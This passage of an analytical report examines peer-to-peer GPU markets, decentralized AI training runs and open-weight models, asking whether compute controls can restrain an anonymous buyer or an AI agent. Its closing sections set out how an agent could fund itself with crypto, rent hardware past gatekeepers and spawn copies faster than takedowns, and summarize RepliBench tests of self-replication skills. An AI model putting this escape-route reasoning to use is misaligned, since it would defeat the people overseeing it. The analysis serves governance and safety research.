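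Revenue was about $2,800 a day, compared with a peak of over $13,000 that Akash reported for February 2025. The $5 million spending milestone that Javed (2026) celebrates in *Q1 2026 Report* is the total since the network began, not for the quarter.

Other sources report higher utilisation than Messari does. A talk description on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, puts Akash's utilisation at about 70 per cent. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* (2026), a promotional guide, puts it above 80 per cent in 2025 and reports 200 to 300 providers, several times as many as Messari found.

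Part of the gap comes from counting different chips. In a request for money to renew contracts for data-center GPUs, Overclock Labs reported average use from December 2024 to November 2025:

| Chip | Average share in use |
|---|---|
| A100 | 61.6% |
| H100 | 59.3% |
| H200 | 57.3% |
| RTX 4090 | 56.1% |

These were popular chips on contracts that Akash's community fund was paying for, so some of the network's best supply existed because of a subsidy. The number of GPUs on offer fell by 57.5 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. The end of the contract period may have contributed, though Messari's figures alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

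Low prices are the markets' main selling point. DEXTools gives $1.20 to $1.80 an hour for an H100 on Akash and $4.50 to $5.50 on Amazon's cloud. Its provider count is a reason for caution about these prices, but the Akash range seems plausible given Messari's figures. If all the revenue in those figures came from GPUs, each GPU earned about $1.40 per hour of use, averaged over many types of chip. Comparisons with a major cloud's list prices also exaggerate the saving, because large customers negotiate discounts. One of Hyperbolic's customers got reserved H100s for 35 per cent less than the on-demand price.

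### Against the world's stock

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power from chipmakers' earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). In December 2025, its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the total at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, with about 300,000 at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year.

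The table compares Akash and Hyperbolic with that stock. It counts every Akash GPU as an H100, which overstates the network's capacity because many are weaker. Hyperbolic says $200 million of capacity connects to its software each year, and the table applies an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour to that figure.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of 15.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, GPUs free to rent | 250 at most | 0.0016% |
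| Akash, all GPUs | 334 at most | 0.0021% |
| Hyperbolic | About 9,100 | 0.06% |
| Needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month | 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Largest site | 300,000 | 1.9% |
| Five largest owners | 11.1 million | 71% |

The world total has since grown. Epoch AI estimated that it tripled during 2025, and Epoch's Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, later put it at around 20 million in May 2026. Akash's supply shrank over roughly the same period.

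Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion. At that rate, the three companies together would spend an amount equal to Akash's quarterly revenue about every 13 seconds, though not all of it would go to AI chips.

A small share of the world's GPUs could still be enough for a particular buyer. For someone who wants to run a few copies of an existing model, 250 free chips are plenty. Training is harder. All of Akash's GPUs, if they were H100s that worked together as well as a normal cluster, would take almost two and a half years to complete a 10^25 FLOP run. Hyperbolic's network handles roughly enough capacity for that run, but a buyer there would have to deal with an identifiable company that has investors and a payment department.

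Owners other than the five largest hold about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and ten thousand chips are about 0.2 per cent of that. Peer-to-peer markets are therefore small mainly because few owners and buyers use them, not because chips are scarce outside the biggest companies.

### Why chip counts mislead

Even with an accurate count of the chips in a group, we would know little about what they can do together, which depends partly on how fast they can exchange data. In a data center, an H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the other GPUs in its server. According to Epoch, a home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is 60,000 times slower. Slow connections matter little for jobs that split into independent pieces, but ordinary training methods require the chips to exchange results constantly.

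A GPU's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090, a popular gaming card, has 24. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in the usual 16-bit format, needs 140 gigabytes for its weights. Holding them takes two H100s or six RTX 4090s, not counting the memory needed to process requests.

Unreliable machines also become a bigger problem as a job grows. Akash's documentation gives expected uptime as more than 99 per cent for established providers and more than 95 per cent for newer ones. If a job needs 100 machines that fail independently, all of them will be up at once only 37 per cent of the time if each has 99 per cent uptime, and less than 1 per cent of the time if each has 95 per cent. Software can work around missing machines, but the buyer still gets less than 100 machines' worth of computing.

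Buyers also care about the contract. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) points out that some need uninterrupted time while others can pause. Some will also accept a larger number of H100s in place of newer chips at the right price. Two H100 clusters may have different networks and storage, which is why Nexithon Technologies considers a standard contract the hardest part of Hyperbolic's plan. An Akash lease has no fixed term, and the provider can close it. The planned forward contracts address some of this with hourly checks on each machine and a search for a replacement if a provider stops, but a replacement elsewhere doesn't restore a fast connection between neighbouring machines.

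These differences also make prices hard to compare. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the American futures regulator (CFTC) sees compute as a fragmented market where buyers and sellers set most prices in private deals. A low advertised price for one H100 on a peer-to-peer site therefore isn't good evidence of what a thousand connected ones would cost.

### Could idle hardware multiply the supply?

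Operators argue that supply could be larger than today's numbers suggest, because so much hardware is idle most of the time. Javed describes home GPUs as otherwise idle. Liberman and Liberman (2026), who founded the computing network Gonka, say in *We watched social media concentrate* that an open network doesn't need to beat the major clouds, since it can limit their power by making them "optional". Sherman (2026), in *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, contrasts businesses' unused chips with start-ups that can't get any.

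If 95 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners were available, they would outnumber Akash's GPUs by about 13,000 to one. But the evidence for such a high figure is weak. Akamai, which sells cloud services, states in its August briefing, *AIインフラに関する8月のブリーフィング*, that business GPUs average about 5 per cent use. The speaker in the accompanying video says that use can be "as low as 5% in some cases", which is a much weaker claim. Neither figure shows how long each idle period lasts. A chip that answers customers' requests for a few seconds every minute is mostly idle, but its owner can't rent it to someone who needs it for a week.

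Epoch also thinks that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips may be idle for long periods, but expects decentralized projects to reach only part of the stock. One precedent is Folding@home, in which volunteers donated spare computing time to simulate proteins. Epoch puts its peak at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, about the peak speed of 2,400 H100s. That would be only 0.015 per cent of the present stock's computing power. Folding@home took an enormous volunteer effort, but it ran on older hardware, so a new project could exceed that peak.

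Owners have good reasons not to rent out their GPUs. A business would have to let strangers run programs on machines that may be connected to its own network. Confidential computing is less help here because it mainly protects the customer from the owner. The income is also small. Akash's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 works out at about $1,450 a month per provider, before electricity and staff costs.

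People with GPUs at home have even less to gain. An RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at launch and draws up to 575 watts. If it rents for 40 cents an hour and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would pay for itself in about nine months of round-the-clock rental. Rented a third of the time, it would take more than two years, and newer cards would be out by then. Homenode, Akash's program for home GPUs, began with a short list of high-end cards that included the RTX 4090 and 5090 (Akash, 2026), so most gaming PCs did not qualify.

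Owners of large sites can usually find better customers outside peer-to-peer markets. Former cryptocurrency mines have the power connections that AI needs, and Akash's early suppliers included miners with GPUs left idle by the 2022 crypto crash. But when the data-center developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in a bitcoin miner in 2026, it planned to convert the miner's sites for the biggest cloud companies (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*).

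The best evidence against a flood of idle hardware comes from the chip shortage. In August 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave had sold out its capacity, and its chief executive said that its newest chips were renting at record prices and even older ones at prices last seen years earlier (Fortune, 2026). High prices should have drawn idle machines onto the market, but Akash had 58 providers in early 2026, down from about 65 when Fierce Network interviewed Osuri for *Is this Kubernetes-based supercloud the future of open source?* some time after the 2022 crash. At the time of the interview, he expected 1,000 within 18 months.

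More supply might not help much, either. Three quarters of Akash's GPUs had no customer in early 2026, even though AI companies were struggling to get chips. Many of those companies want large clusters of recent GPUs for months at a time, and adding thousands of gaming cards would do little to meet that need.

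## Training and running AI on scattered hardware

Many AI jobs don't need a large cluster. How well a job runs on scattered machines depends mostly on how much data those machines have to exchange during the job.

### Which jobs suit scattered machines

The easiest AI work to spread across scattered hardware is running separate copies of a finished model. Each copy sits on one machine and answers its own requests, so only text crosses the network, usually a few kilobytes at a time. A hundred servers in different countries can serve about as many users as a hundred in one building.

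If a model is too big for any available machine, several machines can each hold some of its layers, but this is slow. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every machine before the next can start. With four machines and a delay of 40 milliseconds at each handover, the network alone limits the model to about six tokens a second. BigScience's *Petals*, a program that splits models among volunteers' computers, reaches up to six tokens a second with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. That is enough for a chatbot, but an agent that writes 50,000 tokens to finish a task would need more than two hours.

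Developers are looking for ways around the delay. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) spread a design with 75.8 billion parameters over three hosts on the public internet. It produced a whole passage per trip through the network, but they have trained such models only at a small scale. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a simpler approach, in which the software can run a model on the user's own machine, send the request to another machine, or split a model among several.

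Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples to change how it behaves. In November 2026 the company Nous Research fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 52.8 million tokens. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this nearly eliminated propaganda from the model's answers to 803 test prompts.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. If Nous went through its data once, the job took 6 × 27 billion parameters × 52.8 million tokens, or about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do this in about six hours, and a server with eight of them could finish in under an hour, for roughly $15 at $2.50 per chip per hour. Data preparation and failed attempts cost extra. The whole job fits in one server, so the speed of the internet connection hardly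 matters, and the same is true of fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is most of the work, and separate copies of the model can do it. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. In runs of this type, the copies often keep working with weights that are two to five updates old while new ones download. At 16 bits per weight, a full download for a model of that size is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 12 minutes at 700 megabits per second.

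INTELLECT-2 showed that training on scattered hardware can work, but not that it produces better models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites test results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether the scattered hardware was the cause. Prime Intellect ran the reinforcement learning for the successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

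Training from scratch is the hardest case, because ordinary methods combine the results from every machine after every step.

| Job | What crosses the network | How often | Does it suit a peer-to-peer GPU market today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies answering queries | Text | Each request | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on one server | Training data, finished weights | Start and end | Yes, for small and medium models |
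| Reinforcement learning | Attempts in one direction, new weights in the other | Every few updates | Partly: scattered machines can write attempts |
| One copy split among machines | Results from each group of layers | Each token | Only if speed is unimportant |
| Training from scratch | Changes to all the weights | Each step, or every 20 minutes or so with special methods | Not at a large scale |

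### Distributed and decentralized training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues for separating distributed training from decentralized training, terms that people often use interchangeably. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The main motive is electricity, since the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts and it is hard to get much more than that in one place. In decentralized training, independent owners contribute the hardware over the internet.

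Distributed and decentralized training use the same methods but cause different problems for a regulator. A distributed run by a large AI company has a known operator and sites large enough to find, while a decentralized run might have neither. The paper defines decentralized training strictly, as having no central coordinator, and reports that no project had fully achieved this by 2025. Even its example, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, accepted only approved participants. It is therefore more useful to apply the term to any run on hardware from many independent owners, and then ask who coordinates it.

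Someone who rents machines from several providers and links them to train a model is doing distributed training, even if all the providers are on a peer-to-peer market. The renter doesn't need to persuade strangers to join a shared project, but has to pay for all the hardware.

### How machines train together over slow connections

Ordinary training repeats a short cycle. Each machine reads part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which is how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions. The machines average their gradients, apply the same change and start the next batch. A gradient has one number for every weight, so each cycle moves a file about as large as the model.

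Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 on home connections:

1. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of 63 million, takes about 235,000 updates.
2. For each update, a machine sends and receives 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each, a total of 43 trillion bits.
3. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, that takes about eight days.
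4. The whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training makes the exchanges both rarer and smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a version called SparseLoCo, in which each participant, or peer, has a full copy of the model. One round goes as follows:

1. Every peer starts from the same weights, θ, and takes its own share of the data.
2. Each peer trains alone for 30 ordinary steps. Peer i ends up with weights θᵢ.
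3. It calculates the difference from the shared model, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. It compresses the difference by dividing it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeping only the 64 largest in each block and rounding those to two bits. It saves what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's difference, so that small but persistent changes eventually get through.
5. The peers download each other's compressed differences and average them.
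6. Every peer computes the new shared model, θ − α × (average difference), where α sets the size of the change and was 1 for most of the run. The next round then begins.

Each number kept after compression takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, which is the 146-fold compression the paper reports. Exchanging data once every 30 steps cuts traffic by another factor of 30, for a total reduction of about 4,400-fold. That would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years of transfers to a little over one year, not counting the extra downloads when there are many peers.

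But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. In the experiments that Epoch AI reviews, peers could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grew with the number of peers. Going from one peer to eight was like losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 peers would need six times as much compute as a centralized one, though that is far more peers than anyone has tested.

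SparseLoCo also requires every peer to hold the whole model, so gaming cards can't help train a large one. The alternative is to divide the layers among machines in a chain of stages, but the machines then have to exchange data for every piece of text. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Agora*. In their 8.6-billion-parameter model, a 4,096-token passage would normally produce 671 megabits at each boundary between stages, which would take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. They designed the model so that the same information fits in about a hundredth of the space.

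This approach gets easier with larger models in one respect. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses each boundary but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### Covenant-72B

The largest decentralized training run so far produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI released in March 2026. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion), around a twentieth of the European Union's 10^25 threshold. Ten thousand H100s could do the same computation in a day and a half.

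Participants could join without anyone's approval. They coordinated through a blockchain called Bittensor and earned rewards for useful work. At least 70 contributed at some point, with an average of about 17 per round and never more than 20. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

Covenant scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama-2-70B. It used just over half as much compute as the older model, but some of that improvement probably comes from better training data since 2023. A better comparison is LLM360 K2, a model of similar size trained on slightly more data in an ordinary cluster. K2 scored 65.5 on MMLU and did a little better than Covenant on several other tests. After fine-tuning, K2 scored much higher on school mathematics problems, 79.0 to 63.9. The scattered hardware doesn't seem to have reduced quality much, but neither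 model is close to today's best. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant in 2023 or 2024 but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give, 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 146-fold compression, each peer's difference is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading one and downloading 19 others at those speeds would take over 12 minutes, unless the limits apply to each chip instead of each peer. Even if communication did take 12 minutes, the chips would be working about 60 per cent of the time, so the method would still be practical.

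The hardware is a bigger barrier than the connection. In *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival project, Cruz says a peer with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and argues that almost no one can join at that price. A server like that can also draw around 14 kilowatts, so few of the peers were probably in people's homes. Anyone who rented one had to rent it from a company that could have refused them.

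Twenty such peers cost $1,000 an hour. At the pace the paper describes, the run would take two to three months of continuous work and cost roughly $2 million. Reaching 10^25 FLOP with the same setup would cost around $40 million, about twice the $18 million estimated earlier for renting 10,000 H100s for a month.

### Pluralis-8B

In May and June 2026, the company Pluralis Research used the Agora system to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes helped train it, most of them smaller machines with gaming or workstation cards. The run took 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant's total.

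Avraham and colleagues found that the run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of the chips' advertised computing power as an ordinary H100 cluster. The run also tolerated unreliable machines well. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and when many left at once around step 40,000, the model recovered within a few thousand steps.

However, contributors supplied less of the computing power than the number of nodes suggests. The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran all the machines for the first and last, which made up 30 per cent of the total, and four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were the same type as its others, Pluralis supplied just over half the computing power.

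### Who can still stop these runs

Covenant's peers exchanged their work through R2, a storage service run by the American company Cloudflare. To join, a peer creates a storage folder and posts the folder's location and a read key on the blockchain, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*, an account by the team behind the run. Cloudflare could close a peer's account, but the folders only pass files between participants, so another storage company could probably do the same job.

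The validator is harder to replace. This program checks whether each peer's update improves the model's predictions on a sample of text, then chooses up to 20 updates for the round. To catch people who copy others' work, it also tests whether a peer's update helps more with the data assigned to that peer than with random data. Because the validator chooses the updates, its operator can exclude anyone from any round, though the program itself judges the work without checking who did it.

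In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network it had built on, and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control over a supposedly decentralized system, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). One accusation was that he had suspended the payments that reward work on Covenant's parts of the network. Steeves replied that he has no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

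Covenant's part of the network survived after Covenant left. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the remaining community's plan to start training a trillion-parameter model that May. The group has since released a much smaller one, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, which has 10 billion parameters and came out of an open competition to improve a model. Losing the original team may have set the project back.

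Pluralis had much tighter control. A service called the Authorizer checked each machine's hardware and connection, confirmed that it was running unmodified software, and gave it a signed credential. Other machines refused connections from any machine without one. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a participant by not renewing its credential. It allowed only about 60 contributors at a time and rejected 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because the run was full. The requests came from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 eventually got in.

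Pluralis's own machines also did all the averaging. The paper acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized" and says the long-term aim is a system that works without central coordination. It also claims that no single party ever has the full model. This was true of ordinary contributors, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and could have assembled the full model. A court order against the company would have been enough to end the run.

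These controls exist partly because open participation causes problems. In June 2025, Cruz and his colleagues launched a 15-billion-parameter run that anyone could join, and it failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. Future projects may find ways to manage without a gatekeeper, but they will need another way to handle these problems.

Public recruitment also makes a training run visible. Pluralis published a live dashboard of its participants' locations, and Covenant's peers registered on a public blockchain. Someone trying to train a dangerous model in secret would gain little from recruiting strangers. Decentralized training seems more likely to improve openly available models than to hide a private project.

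### Larger runs since March

Since March 2026, nobody appears to have finished a decentralized training run with more compute than Covenant's. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Cruz explains that it was a two-day test, which stopped after 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. It used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centers and did not yet allow outsiders to join. It ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of machines in one place, but at 9,000 tokens a second it would take almost four years to process as much text as Covenant's run did.

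The largest open project in 2026 uses conventional hardware. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model whose training anyone can watch. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing power. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the training uses 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems (792 GPUs) and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of compute. One donor has therefore given an open project more than five times the compute that Covenant gathered from at least 70 participants.

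| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware and access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10bn | 1tn | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s, approved participants | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience (2025) | 40bn | 1.2tn | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72bn | 1.1tn | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 peers a round with at least 8 B200s each, open to anyone | Lidin and colleagues |
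| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6bn | 500bn | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 contributors at a time, plus Pluralis's machines | Avraham and colleagues |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100bn | 1.1bn | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 A100s, no outsiders | Cruz |
| Marin (2026), not decentralized | 535bn, 23bn in use per token | 18tn | 2.7 × 10^24 | 792 donated GPUs | Open Athena, Huxiu |

### Can decentralized training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, mainly because it doesn't expect the networks to gather enough hardware.

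The arithmetic is roughly right. The gap would shrink 4-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. A gap of about 2,000-fold would take five and a half, so the stated gap may be rounded. But the result is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 20-fold annual growth on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If that increase took a full five years, the annual rate would be about 14-fold, and catching up would take six and a half years.

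Growth since then has been slower. Covenant used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, a run from the year before. At 20-fold annual growth, a run about nine times Covenant's size should have followed within nine months of March 2026.

The starting gap may also be wider than Epoch AI estimated. It put the network then training Covenant at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data center. The amount of text per round in Lidin and colleagues' paper implies only about 8 × 10^16, which would make the gap nearly 4,000-fold.

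Epoch AI estimates how large these networks could become from two precedents, one of which is Folding@home. A network that sustained that project's peak speed for 100 days could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the largest models of 2023 and 2024. This estimate is generous, because training rarely reaches even half of a chip's peak speed. Folding@home also gave volunteers separate simulations, so their machines didn't have to exchange updates as they would in training.

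The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment and buildings worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centers, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's chips can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much investment an open network can attract. Bitcoin attracts investment by paying miners in a coin they can sell. A training network that gives its model away needs another source of money. Pluralis hopes to solve this by withholding the full weights from individual contributors, so that the group can charge for using the model.

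From these precedents, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025, and that the current growth could last three to six years. Those figures don't match, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. The three-to-six-year range fits growth of 4-fold a year, the rate at which the gap shrinks. If the size estimates are right, decentralized networks would reach their maximum size well before catching up, which strengthens Epoch AI's doubts.

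### Improving methods and open weights

Decentralized training could be dangerous even if it falls short of the frontier. As methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement halved every year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026, less than three times Covenant's total. Frontier companies benefit from the same improvements, so they could stay far ahead. But a specific danger, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, depends on whether a model passes some fixed level of ability, which decentralized runs could eventually do.

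For now, though, downloading a capable model is easier than training one. Many developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights for anyone to run. Ornith (2026) released a family of these models in August. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, scored 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, compared with 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On DeepSWE, a software test, it scored 56.0 and Opus scored 59.0. The smallest has 9 billion parameters and a version that runs on phones.

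The largest Ornith model needs 794 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits per parameter, which takes at least ten H100s. It would fit on three if compressed to 4 bits, probably with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning an existing model can also take very little compute. The Nous Research job used about 1/55,000 of the compute used to train Covenant, and it started from a model that someone else had already paid to train.

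*Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that publishing weights doesn't spread a model's abilities as widely as it might seem, because running many copies still takes a lot of specialised hardware, usually in large data centers. This is a good argument about large numbers of copies. Even if all of Akash's roughly 250 free GPUs were H100s in suitable groups, they could hold only about 80 compressed copies of the largest Ornith model. The argument is less reassuring about someone who needs only a few, since separate copies don't have to be in the same data center.

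Open weights therefore shift much of the control from whoever rents out chips to whoever decides to publish a model. That decision is still a chokepoint, because training a strong model usually takes a large cluster and an identifiable developer. But the developer loses this control over a model once it is published, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. If developers stopped publishing their best models, people could keep using and fine-tuning the ones they already had, and decentralized training would become more important as a source of new ones.

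## Could an AI agent or unidentified buyer use the whole chain?

Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, so a buyer who wants to run one needs only hardware and a way to pay for it. The buyer could be an anonymous person or an AI agent, which is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a wallet, that let it act. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that such a buyer could get from money to running hardware without going through a gatekeeper. The chain has six links: obtaining something of value, holding it, converting it, finding a seller who accepts it, keeping the hardware running, and paying again next month.

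### One refusal closes a path, but not the others

A buyer has to get through every link in a path, so a single refusal blocks that path. But the buyer can then try another, so a government that wants to stop the buyer needs a working gatekeeper on every path.

Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the six links. The chance of completing the path is then 0.8^6, or 26 per cent. With five separate paths like this, the chance that at least one works rises to 1 − (1 − 0.26)^5, or 78 per cent. But if all five paths run through the same company, and it turns away four buyers in five, the chance of success can't exceed 20 per cent, however many ways there are to move the money.

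Control is therefore strongest where paths meet. A buyer can hold and convert money in many ways, but every path ends at a physical machine whose owner can switch it off, so the fourth premise is false if taken literally. A more realistic version is that nobody along the path has both the power to stop the buyer and a reason to do so.

| Link | Who can stop the buyer | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
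| Obtaining value | Exchanges, banks, work platforms | Some people pay or give coins directly |
| Holding it | Stablecoin issuers | Nobody has reported the address, or the coin has no issuer |
| Converting it | Website operators, some validators | The trade looks ordinary |
| Finding a seller | Clouds, marketplaces, payment firms, GPU owners | The seller asks for little information |
| Keeping the hardware running | GPU owners, data centers, internet providers | They can't tell what the job is for |
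| Paying again | All of the above, every month | Nothing has changed since last month |

A person with savings can easily obtain funds, though buying coins at a regulated exchange leaves a record. Obtaining funds may be the hardest step in the chain for an agent without a human sponsor. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent has no personal identity to show a bank but can use a crypto wallet with only a key.

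Holding and converting the money are much easier. A budget of $1 million a month comes to about $1,370 an hour. The plain trading pool described earlier, with $10 million on one side, could convert each hour's amount with a shortfall of about 0.01 per cent, plus fees. Issuers can freeze stablecoins, but they rarely have a reason to freeze those of a buyer nobody has reported.

There are fewer options at the fourth link. Qu and colleagues list services such as OpenRouter that accept crypto for access to AI models, and emerging cloud services that accept it for servers. Most such services have an operator who can refuse a customer even if the service accepts crypto. Akash's wallet-only route comes closest to having no such operator, but it offers few chips.

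The need to keep paying makes the last two links harder than they look. If a buyer has a 10 per cent chance of losing the hardware each month, the chance of keeping it for a year is 0.9^12, or 28 per cent. An agent could respond by running copies in several places. Qu and colleagues express the condition for surviving this way as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start working and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut them down. With 20 copies and a 10 per cent monthly loss, the agent would need more than two successful replacements a month to grow. Each replacement means finding another seller and paying another bill.

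### What $1 million a month buys

Prices have risen above the $2.50 per H100-hour used in earlier examples. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October 2026. The two figures come from different data, so bargaining alone doesn't explain the gap. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for 28 November.

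The table assumes a month of 730 hours and chips that achieve 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Price per H100-hour | Chips for $1 million a month | FLOP in a month |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (earlier examples) | 548 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October) | 500 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| $2.95 (implied price, November) | 464 | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October) | 388 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

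At the November price, the buyer gets about as much computing in a month as the whole Covenant-72B training run used. The European Union's 10^25 threshold is about 20 times higher, so reaching it would take 20 months or a budget of roughly $20 million. The largest companies' training runs use even more computing than that threshold.

The open markets probably can't supply those 464 chips. Akash had about 250 free GPUs of all types in early 2026. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed 11 Vast.ai offers for the two H100 versions it tracked there. Even if each offer were a full server of eight chips, that would be only 88. Across all H100s, H200s and newer Nvidia data-center chips, the tracker listed 52 offers, or 416 chips on the same generous assumption. Many of these cost far more than an H100, and they would be hard to use for training because they would be in different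 places.

Outside these markets, 464 chips is a small order, about 0.01 per cent of the H100-equivalents that belong to owners other than the five largest. A buyer with $1 million a month would therefore probably turn to a specialised GPU company, which would want a contract with a named customer. But the company would learn little from the name about what the customer plans to do.

The budget goes much further for someone who only wants to run a model. A compressed copy of the largest Ornith model fits on three H100s, which together cost about $6,500 a month at $2.95 an hour each. Peer-to-peer markets can supply three chips, and a person with crypto could rent them from owners who have no reason to object, so the realistic version of the premise seems to hold at this scale. It probably fails at a few hundred chips and clearly fails at the 10,000 needed to reach the EU threshold in a month.

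### What agents can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced the RepliBench tests in April 2025. They cover skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, including passing know-your-customer checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. They fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent.

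The top models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to it. The tasks were simplified, and AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

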